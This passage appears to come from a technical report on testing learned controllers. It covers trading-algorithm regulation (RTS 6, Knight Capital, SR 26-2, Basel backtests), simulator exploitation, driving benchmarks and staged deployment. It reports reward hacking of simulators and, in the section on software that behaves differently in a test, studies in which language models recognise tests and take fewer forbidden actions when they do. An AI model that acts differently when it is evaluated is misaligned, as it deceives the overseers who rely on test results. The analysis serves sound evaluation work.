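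The annual review includes the stress tests in Article 10. The firm checks that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and twice its highest trading volume over the same period. These tests mainly measure capacity, so an algorithm could pass them and still make bad trading decisions.

The result also depends on how the firm measures the peak, because Article 10 does not specify a unit of time. Suppose a firm's busiest day had 10 million messages over 8.5 hours, or about 330 a second on average, but its busiest second had 20,000. Doubling the daily total and spreading it evenly would test the firm's systems at about 650 messages a second, while doubling the busiest second would test them at 40,000. The peak also comes from a six-month window, so after a quiet half-year, twice the peak may be well below the traffic of a market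 crash.

A person chosen by senior management must review any material change to the live system before it is made (Article 11). The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately at every venue ("kill functionality", Article 12). Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so the firm may still have a large position to sell.

### ESMA's 2026 briefing and retrained algorithms

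RTS 6 requires new tests after a "material" or "substantial" change but defines neither word. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, defines a material change in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include new order types, new markets, a different data supplier, and retraining or modifying a machine-learning component.

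ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retrains a policy every week, and each version places orders 1% larger than the last. No single update looks important, but after a year the orders are 68% larger. The firm would miss this if it compared each new version only with its predecessor, so it should compare each one with the last fully tested version.

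ESMA's briefing is non-binding, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it. In its summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS nevertheless advises firms to treat the briefing as a statement of what supervisors expect. That seems sensible, since ESMA encourages national supervisors to use it in their inspections.

Firms also differ in what they count as one strategy. Some group many instruments and venues under a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands. A firm that groups them broadly might test an algorithm on one heavily traded share and treat the result as evidence for a thinly traded one. ESMA therefore defines a strategy by its trading objective and says each one must be testable and distinguishable.

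Much of the briefing concerns pre-trade controls, which check each order before it leaves the firm. After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, national supervisors reviewed these controls in 2024 and found that practices varied and weren't always robust. RTS 6 requires limits on price, order value, order volume, the number of messages, and how often a strategy can repeat automatically. ESMA expects these limits to be "hard blocks" that a trader can't override alone.

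Such limits are especially useful for a learned policy because they don't depend on how it behaved in simulation. If a network responds to an unfamiliar market by trying to buy a hundred times the usual quantity, the limit blocks the order. ESMA names reinforcement learning among the techniques whose risks firms should consider when they set the limits. Firms also need to test the limits before they go live and after any event that suggests they aren't working.

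ESMA notes that algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, unlike a learned insulin controller that needs a notified body's review. It expects supervisors to check how firms cover AI in their annual self-assessments. It also interprets RTS 6 as requiring algorithms to be explainable, because compliance staff must have a general understanding of how they work. The briefing doesn't specify how to test an explanation. A firm could clearly describe a neural network's inputs and training and still be unable to predict what it would do in a crash.

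### The US market-access rule and Knight Capital

In the US, the market-access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let their customers do so. A broker must have automatic controls that block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. Every year, the broker must review these controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The certification covers the controls around the trading system, not the quality of any particular algorithm.

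Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because one of its servers had the wrong software. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes how this happened:

1. Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders. An old function in the router, Power Peg, was supposed to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers.
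2. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted filled shares to another part of the program. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the eighth.
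5. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached all eight servers. Seven processed them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without stopping.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost about $10 million a minute. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which caused more orders to activate Power Peg.

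Even a perfect simulation of the new code would not have prevented the loss, because the eighth server wasn't running it. Knight could have caught the mistake by comparing the hash of the code on each server, a short value calculated from a file's contents, with the hash of the tested version. For a learned policy, this check should cover the network's weights, the settings, and the code that prepares its inputs. If the policy learned from prices scaled between 0 and 1 and the live system sends it prices in dollars, its outputs will be meaningless even if the weights are correct.

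RTS 6 now requires firms to record who made and approved each change, but that record doesn't prove that the change reached every machine. Knight's safeguards outside the algorithm were also weak. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any control that could stop trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA asks firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, partly to stop loops of this kind.

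The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market-access rule. It also faulted the chief executive's certificate, which described the firm's compliance processes but did not certify that the controls met the rule.

### What US bank supervisors expect of models

Banks use models to forecast losses, price loans, estimate trading costs and choose trades. For 15 years, US supervisors assessed these models under guidance called SR 11-7. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

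The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes three parts of validation. To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. In ongoing monitoring, they check whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

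Suppose a bank's model predicts that buying a certain block of shares will cost 0.10% in market impact, but 200 such purchases cost an average of 0.16%. Outcomes analysis would reveal this error, which the developer's own simulations might share. The bank can then adjust or rebuild the model, or use it only for smaller orders. Under SR 26-2, the bank decides how large an error has to be before it acts.

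Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs a model before then, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely, much as RTS 6 limits a newly deployed algorithm. A bank that buys a model from a vendor may not see the code or training data, but it should still check the model's performance.

SR 26-2 keeps much of SR 11-7's method but applies it more loosely. The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes that SR 11-7 had no asset threshold.

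| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | No size threshold | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets, and smaller ones with significant model risk |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones; excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
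| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Failure to follow the guidance | No promise of leniency | Will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism |

Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of the law or an unsafe practice.

The exclusion covers only generative AI, which produces material such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. Other AI models remain within the guidance, including neural networks that forecast share prices. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a trading policy trained by reinforcement learning. Such a policy generates no text, but it acts on its own, and SR 26-2 doesn't define "agentic", so a bank could argue either way. The most cautious approach would be to treat the policy as a model, since regulators expect banks to control excluded systems too, and the guidance doesn't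 specify how.

### The argument over looser guidance

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose. She adds in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) that new technologies may need a different approach. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, similarly told the ABA Banking Journal (2026) that applying pre-generative-AI guidance to current systems had created uncertainty and held back innovation.

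There is also a safety argument for lighter rules. According to the American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, SR 11-7 was designed to prevent the use of bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models. If validation takes a year, a bank may spend that year using a crude spreadsheet instead of a more accurate model. This argument is strongest for small models whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice.

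The Bank Policy Institute, a trade association for banks, had called for the repeal of SR 11-7, but *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reports that some senior model risk executives at banks disagreed and wanted consistent supervision. They had some interest in keeping rules that made their departments important, but they also knew how models fail in practice. A validator who can cite a supervisor's expectations is in a stronger position when a profitable trading desk wants to skip a test.

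American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the problems with AI, especially agentic AI, on their own. The guidance is now least specific about the systems with the shortest track record. Excluding these systems from it may still be better than applying a method designed for credit scores, but only if something more suitable follows.

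The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to banks' use of AI. Such a request collects opinions and does not create rules. It was still a plan in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies don't appear to have published it by mid-October 2026.

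Two related documents have appeared since April, but neither fills the gap. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes an FDIC request for information that mentions agentic AI but concerns examinations of banks' computer systems. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* covers proposed guidance on outside suppliers, which is open for comment until 16 November 2026 and would also be non-enforceable.

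Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US regulators have asked banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions, and how they would shut them down. These are sensible questions, and RTS 6 requires similar controls of trading firms. But the report relies on anonymous sources, and private questions don't give banks a shared standard. A bank can't tell beforehand whether its answer will be good enough, or whether regulators accepted a weaker one from a competitor.

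### Two tests with numerical thresholds

Bank regulators are much more specific about the models that banks use to calculate capital for trading losses. These models forecast losses and do not trade, so they aren't controllers. They are relevant here because regulators have set numerical thresholds for how closely the forecasts must match actual results, which no regulator has done for simulated markets or virtual patients.

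The older test comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards. Each day, the bank's model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days, a figure called value at risk. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate model should therefore have about 2.5 exceptions, or days with a larger loss than the forecast. The committee sorts the count into three zones:

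- Green, 0 to 4 exceptions: no extra capital
- Amber, 5 to 9 exceptions: extra capital, rising with the count
- Red, 10 or more exceptions: the maximum extra capital, and a presumption that the model is faulty

Under the older rules, the bank multiplies its risk figure by 3 in the green zone and by 4 in the red zone. The newer rules use 1.5 and 2. Either way, reaching the red zone raises this part of the capital requirement by a third.

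How well this test works follows from the binomial formula. If each day has an independent probability p of an exception, then

P(k exceptions) = [250! / (k!(250 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

Adding up the probabilities for each zone gives:

| True frequency of exceptions | Green, % | Amber, % | Red, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days (an accurate model) | 89.2 | 10.8 | 0.02 |
| 2% of days | 43.9 | 53.1 | 3.0 |
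| 3% of days | 12.8 | 65.1 | 22.1 |

An accurate model almost never falls in the red zone, but a model that has exceptions twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of a green result. A year of daily data is a small sample for an event expected on one day in 100. The formula also assumes that days are independent, whereas large losses tend to cluster in volatile periods. A model could therefore have the correct average exception rate over a year and still fail repeatedly in a single bad month.

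Counting exceptions also ignores their size. If the forecast is $10 million, a loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million each count once. Tests of controllers have a similar problem when they count failures without recording how much harm each one did.

The newer test, profit-and-loss attribution, checks whether a bank's risk model leaves out something important about a particular trading desk's positions. For each of the last 250 trading days, the bank calculates the profit or loss on unchanged positions in two ways. The hypothetical profit or loss comes from the full pricing system the bank uses for its accounts, and the other figure comes from the simpler pricing inside the risk model. Neither includes fees or trades made during the day, so the test compares the risk model with a better model fed by real prices, not with the money the desk actually made.

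The bank then compares the two series with two statistics. The Spearman correlation, which robotics researchers use to compare simulated and real rankings, shows whether the good and bad days come in the same order. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares how often results of different sizes occur:

KS = largest value of |F(x) − G(x)| over all x

F(x) is the share of days when the hypothetical result is x or less, and G(x) is the share of days when the risk model's result is x or less. For example, if the full pricing system shows losses of at least $1 million on 20% of days and the risk model shows them on 10%, the statistic is at least 0.10.

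| Zone | Condition | Consequence for the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Spearman above 0.80 and KS below 0.09 | The bank may use its own model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | The bank may use its own model but must hold extra capital |
| Red | Spearman below 0.70 or KS above 0.12 | The bank must use the regulators' standard method |

Each statistic detects errors that the other misses. If the risk model's gains and losses are always half the correct size, the days still rank in the right order and the Spearman correlation is 1. But if the results are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the long-run KS statistic is about 0.16, well into the red zone. If the model instead produced the correct gains and losses but assigned them to days at random, the KS statistic would be zero and the Spearman correlation would be close to zero.

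The thresholds still allow sizeable errors. If the risk model's results are always 30% too small, the long-run KS statistic under the same assumptions is about 0.085, just inside the green zone. Chance variation over 250 days could push the desk into amber, but a green result doesn't show that the model gets the size of losses right. Backtesting may catch errors that the attribution test misses, so the newer rules also backtest each desk. A bank loses permission to use its model for a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level.

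The exception count has been part of capital rules in the EU, the UK and the US since the 1990s. Profit-and-loss attribution belongs to a later package. Canada and Japan introduced it in 2024 for banks that use their own models. The EU postponed its version to January 2027, the UK postponed the rules for banks' own models to January 2028, and the US has no version in force.

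## Where simulated results fail to predict deployed behaviour

When a controller performs well in simulation but badly in deployment, the remedy depends on the cause. A more accurate physics model won't fix a driving test in which the other cars can't react, and more realistic traffic won't help if the software detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

### Training finds the simulator's mistakes

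A learning program searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward, and exploiting a mistake in the simulator may earn more than good control does. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning programs that surprised their developers. In one, two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The simulator let agents propel themselves without touching the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use it.

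Neural-network simulators have similar faults. In another account, a controller practised the video game Doom inside a network that had learned to imitate the game. It found ways of moving that made the monsters' fireballs vanish as they formed, but this trick didn't work in the real game.

Odd behaviour can also come from the reward. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found that a simulated car sometimes learned to wait at green traffic lights. A popular reward gave it credit for standing still at a red light, and the simulator's lights stayed red for long periods, so waiting for the next red was an easy way to earn reward. They replaced this with a reward based mainly on progress along the route. A similar change wouldn't have stopped the box surfing, because the seekers already had the right goal and the error was in the simulator's physics.

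More training can make a policy perform worse in deployment. Suppose ordinary insulin controllers keep glucose in range 80% of the time, in the simulator and in people, but one candidate in 10,000 exploits a simulator fault and scores 95% in the simulator and only 20% in people. If the developer tries n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest simulated score, the chance of selecting one that exploits the fault is 1 − 0.9999^n, which rises with n.

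| Candidates tried | Chance of choosing an exploiter, % | Average simulated score, % | Average real score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 80.1 | 79.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 81.4 | 74.3 |
| 10,000 | 63.2 | 89.5 | 42.1 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9 | 95.0 | 20.0 |

Reinforcement learning can find an error in the simulator much faster than random search can, because it repeatedly makes small changes to the policy that raise its score. Testing the highest-scoring policy on new simulated episodes removes the effect of luck, but the simulator's error is still present in every episode.

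Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured how large the effect can be. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh rebuilt versions of it from the only recording its developers had released, 200 seconds of walking without a fall, and trained policies inside them. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of episodes there, but in all 80 episodes when he ran them in a conventional physics simulator. The rebuilt networks, trained on data with no falls, almost never predicted one, and the policies were moving in ways far from anything in the recording.

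Singh worked alone, without a real robot, and his first rebuilt versions lacked a safeguard that penalises the policy where the network's predictions are uncertain. Policies he trained in the developers' released version did walk in the physics simulator, and the developers report that their method also produced policies that worked on real hardware. So learned simulators can be good enough for training, but the usual accuracy checks may not identify which ones are. Singh made 18 new versions of the released network by adjusting it with data from the physics simulator. All 18 predicted the robot's motion more accurately one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk.

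A better check was to run a policy already known to walk inside each version of the simulator. How well it followed commands had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked. All the versions descended from one network, so the check may mainly have measured how far each had moved from the original. The check also requires a trusted controller, which the developer of a first product may not have. The developer of an insulin controller could use an existing product with clinical results. If people using Control-IQ averaged 71% of the time in the target glucose range in its trial and the simulator gives 85% under the same conditions, the developer should find out why before training a new controller.

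*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends running simple scripted policies before training, including one that acts at random, one that does nothing and one known to be bad. If a controller that gives no insulin keeps the blood glucose of a virtual patient with type 1 diabetes in range, the simulator is broken. These runs can also reveal common programming errors, such as counters that carry over from one episode to the next. They probably wouldn't have revealed the box surfing, because scripted policies aren't optimised to exploit the simulator.

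The developer can also correct the simulator in the situations the policy is likely to reach. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains a second program, called a critic, to find where the simulator's predictions are wrong, then collects more data there. In its example, an agent has to pass through a narrow, windy gap in a wall. The first simulator learned from random movements and predicted poorly at the gap, so the critic directed later data collection there. This method is practical for a robot in a padded room, but not for insulin dosing if it would mean giving patients overdoses to collect data.

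A simple simulator can still be useful. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) used human demonstrations to train a robot to pick up objects, then tested it in a fast simulator with unrealistic images. The robot succeeded in 83% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, compared with 25% and 21% for a rival policy. An evaluator who hadn't seen the simulated scores also tested four versions of the policy on a real robot, and the results agreed well with those from simulation. The team used simulated failures to improve its data but never trained the policy to maximise its simulated score, so the policy had little opportunity to exploit the simulator.

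Training in a simple simulator can work too. *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (2017) describes a robot that learned to pivot an object, a task that depends heavily on friction. It found that policies from a simple simulator did better on the real robot than policies from more detailed ones. The simple simulator's designers had concentrated on the main sources of uncertainty, including how the robot carries out a command. If friction varies from run to run, a policy can't depend on one exact value.

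### Traffic that can't react

The planner in a self-driving car chooses where the car should go next. Developers often test planners on recorded traffic because it contains real roads and drivers. The planner controls one car, and the others repeat their recorded movements.

Suppose a human driver travelled at 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. A more cautious planner drives the same stretch at 13 metres per second. In replay, the car behind keeps its recorded speed, so it hits the planner's car after 10 seconds. Replay can also make a planner look better than it is. If a driver in the recording stopped to let the human merge, that car will stop for a planner that merges much more timidly or rudely.

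nuPlan, a widely used driving benchmark, offers both replayed traffic and cars that react by a fixed rule. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that the reactive cars follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed to whatever is ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react in either version, because its developers considered their behaviour too hard to model. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, later replaced the rule with a neural network that imitates human traffic.

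The table compares the results using nuPlan's 0-to-100 score for progress, safety and comfort. The figures for general scenes come from Jaeger's team and those for hard scenes from Peng's team.

| Driver | General scenes, replayed traffic | General scenes, rule-based traffic | Hard scenes, rule-based traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 93.5 | 80.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
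| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitates humans) | 89.6 | 82.7 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (imitates humans) | 84.6 | 76.1 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 91.3 | 90.6 | not tested | not tested |

When the simulated traffic began to react, the recorded human lost 13 points while driving the same route in the same way. Only the other cars had changed, so that drop must come from the simulated traffic. The two planners that imitate humans lost 7 to 9 points, possibly for the same reason rather than because they can't deal with other drivers.

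On the hard scenes, the ranking of PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner reverses when learned traffic replaces rule-based traffic. PDM-Closed uses the same car-following rule as the rule-based traffic, which may have given it an advantage in that test. Peng and colleagues conclude that the learned traffic makes the comparison fairer. It looks more realistic by their measures, but it may have its own bias, since the traffic model and Diffusion Planner are similar kinds of neural network. Only the cars most likely to interact with the planner react, and the rest still replay the recording, which probably helps the recorded human. Neither team compared its scores with results on real roads, so we can't tell which ranking is right.

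Tests with replayed traffic are still common. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports results from a current driving challenge in which the other cars replay their recordings, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) does the same for 1,000 test scenes. Replay is reasonable for quick, repeatable tests in which the planner stays close to the human's path. It becomes less reliable as the planner departs from that path, which it must do to drive better than the human.

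NAVSIM, another popular benchmark, is an even narrower test. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the planner in NAVSIM's first version makes one plan from recorded observations, and the simulator follows it for a few seconds. The planner in *DriveZero* (2026) scored 95.8 on this test, and the human driver scored 94.8. The planner received the exact positions of surrounding objects, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Its score is good evidence that it plans sensibly over a few seconds, but not that it drives more safely than a person.

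Interactive tests also need checking. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a leading interactive benchmark, depended mostly on software details and on how each drive was divided into segments. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes Bench2Drive's traffic as reactive, while Peng's team lists the benchmark as non-reactive. A certifier should ask which road users respond to the planner, and how.

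A developer can run the planner against all three kinds of traffic, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) does, and include the recorded human driver each time to check the simulator. If the human starts crashing, the developer should repair the traffic before judging the planner.

### Events that nobody simulated

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions. No one was injured. Waymo updated its fleet over the following weeks and formally recalled the earlier software in February 2024.

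Waymo's software relies heavily on machine learning, and the company runs many simulations. Simulating more miles of ordinary traffic would not have solved this problem. If an event happens once in a million miles, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 randomly chosen miles won't include it. If the simulator can't produce a badly towed truck, even a billion simulated miles won't include one.

The second collision also shows why fleet size can mislead. Cars running the same software share the same blind spot, so a thousand cars facing one unusual situation don't provide a thousand independent chances to handle it well.

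One missed event doesn't show that a system is dangerous overall. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Waymo was evaluating its own cars, and crashes that severe are rare enough to leave a wide margin of error, but the comparison is much better evidence about overall safety than two minor collisions.

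Developers could have caught this fault by simulating cases that break the usual assumptions, such as a vehicle that faces one way and moves another. For an insulin controller, they might simulate a wearer who eats a large meal and then vomits, so that the insulin arrives without the food. People who treat patients or drive tow trucks will think of cases that programmers won't, so it makes sense to ask them.

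Slow drift is harder to notice, because the simulator may have been accurate when the developer built it. In 2022, Luo and colleagues described a learned controller for commercial cooling systems that saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at another. Wear and maintenance change how pumps and chillers perform, so a controller fitted to last year's records may slowly become less suitable. Retraining on recent data can help, but the retrained controller needs a new test.

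A developer can simulate drift by changing the system during an episode. If a virtual patient's response to insulin weakens by 1% a day, it will be 26% weaker after 30 days. Separate 48-hour episodes with a fixed patient would not test whether the controller can handle that change.

### Software that behaves differently in a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to recognise the tests. In the official test, a car stands with its wheels on rollers while a driver follows a published speed schedule. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In 2017, Contag and colleagues found that it also compared the distance covered since the engine started with the pattern of known test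 cycles. If the readings matched a test, the car ran its emission controls fully. On the road, it could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone could not easily explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

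The EU had started work on a road test before the scandal, and in September 2017 it began requiring one for new car models in addition to the laboratory test. The car is driven on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, carrying portable instruments. At first, diesel cars could emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams, but the EU later reduced this allowance. The rules still restrict the temperature, altitude and style of driving, so a manufacturer could design a car that keeps emissions low only under those conditions. But a test in ordinary traffic is much harder for a car's software to detect than one on rollers.

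Some language models can recognise tests without anyone programming them to. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked several models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. The best did clearly better than chance but worse than people. Later that year, Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer hidden, forbidden actions when they recognised a test. A good result in an obvious test may therefore overstate how well such a model behaves once deployed. However, recognising a test doesn't always change how a model behaves, and these experiments don't show that models generally set out to deceive their testers.

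They also provide little evidence about simpler controllers. A network that reads only glucose levels and past insulin doses has no concept of a test, but it can still learn to respond to a cue that exists only in the simulator. Suppose every episode lasts 48 hours and the controller can also see how much time has passed. A large dose in the last half hour might lower glucose slightly before the episode ends, with no penalty for the dangerous fall that comes afterwards. In use, the controller could give a real person the same dose at the same elapsed time.

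The developer can catch this by varying the length of the episodes and continuing each one for several hours after the controller stops acting. The developer can also train a simple program to distinguish simulated sensor readings from real ones. If it succeeds easily, the controller could be using the same differences, and the developer should identify them.

Physical tests can also contain misleading clues. Dharna's team describes an experiment in which a program was supposed to evolve a circuit that generated a steady signal. The program instead evolved a radio receiver that picked up signals from computers in the laboratory. The circuit scored well on the test bench but would probably have failed in another room.

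### Balloons and drones that succeeded in real flight

Loon, a subsidiary of Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. A balloon could steer only by rising or sinking to find wind blowing in a useful direction. In 2020, Bellemare and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Atari studies, reported on a controller that learned in simulation to keep a balloon within 50 kilometres of a chosen point.

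The simulated winds used to train Loon's learned balloon controller came from a detailed reconstruction of past weather, which combines real measurements with a weather model. The reconstruction was too smooth to train on directly and understated the uncertainty in the winds, so Loon's researchers added random variation. In flight, the controller received forecasts corrected with the balloon's own wind measurements, and an estimate of each forecast's uncertainty. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, it kept balloons in range more of the time than Loon's earlier hand-written controller.

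Loon's balloon controller succeeded in weather that nobody could control. The task was also forgiving, since the controller only had to choose between rising, sinking and staying level. A poor choice usually meant drifting off course and coming back later. Loon closed in 2021, so there is no long record of how the controller handled ageing balloons or unusual years.

Drone racing allows much less time to recover. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues reported that Swift, a learned controller, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The indoor track had seven gates, and Swift used only its onboard camera and motion sensors.

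Swift, an autonomous drone, first learned to fly in an ordinary physics simulator. The researchers then flew it on the real track while external cameras recorded its exact position. They compared these flights with the simulator's predictions and modelled the unexpected forces on the drone and the errors in its estimate of its position. They added both models to the simulator and continued training there. Less than a minute of real flight data was enough for this correction because the data came from the same drone flying the same track at similar speeds.

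Those conditions were narrow. Swift relied on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in the lighting could have caused errors. It had also learned to fly alone. Of the ten races it lost, four involved a collision with the opponent, four involved a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. A certifier could reasonably accept the simulated results for fast solo flight on that track, but not for flying near people or other drones.

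An insulin developer could copy parts of both methods, for example by adding realistic uncertainty to simulated meals and correcting the sensor model with real readings. Swift's test flights would be much harder to copy. Swift could crash at racing speed with nobody on board, but a serious mistake by an insulin controller could harm a patient, so the developer needs an accurate simulator before the controller makes one.

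### Releasing a controller in stages

A developer can reduce the harm from a fault that testing missed by giving the controller to a few users first and expanding only if the results are good. For example, an insulin controller might have a fault that causes one severe event per 10,000 days of use, and reports might take 14 days to reach the manufacturer.

| Wearers | Average wait for the first event | Further events expected before the report arrives |
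|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 days | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 2.4 hours | 140 |

Starting with 100 wearers avoids most of the harm, but a short trial of that size will probably miss the fault. Even if the fault exists, there is a 74% chance that nobody will have a severe event in 30 days. A manufacturer that treats that result as proof of safety and expands at once to 100,000 wearers could cause about ten severe events a day. Expanding to 1,000 wearers first would be safer, because if the fault existed, there would be only a 5% chance of 30 days without a severe event.

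Early users also provide evidence that doesn't depend on injuries. The manufacturer can compare their time below 70 mg/dL with the simulator's prediction, or randomly assign some users to the previous version and compare the two groups. If it can match real days to simulated ones, it can also use Badithela and colleagues' paired correction. It should track specific faults as well as the main score, because two walking robots with similar simulated returns may fall at different rates on real hardware (*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators*, 2025).

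Monitoring works best when performance declines gradually. If average time in range falls by half a point a month, the manufacturer has time to investigate before many people are harmed. A sudden fault needs an automatic limit, such as a maximum dose or a cap on a trading firm's position. Knight Capital lost most of its money in about 45 minutes, too quickly for a weekly review to help.

The early users in a staged deployment also have to resemble the later ones. Testing an insulin controller on a hundred experienced adults who tell it about every meal won't show how it treats a child who forgets to, and running a trading algorithm on small orders won't show the cost of large ones. Each expansion to a new group therefore needs its own small first stage.

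Even a well-planned release may reveal a fault only after it has hurt someone. The first Waymo collision with the towed pickup could have warned the company, but a second taxi hit the same truck within minutes. If a fault in an insulin controller first shows up as severely low blood sugar during the night, monitoring may protect other wearers, but not the person already affected.
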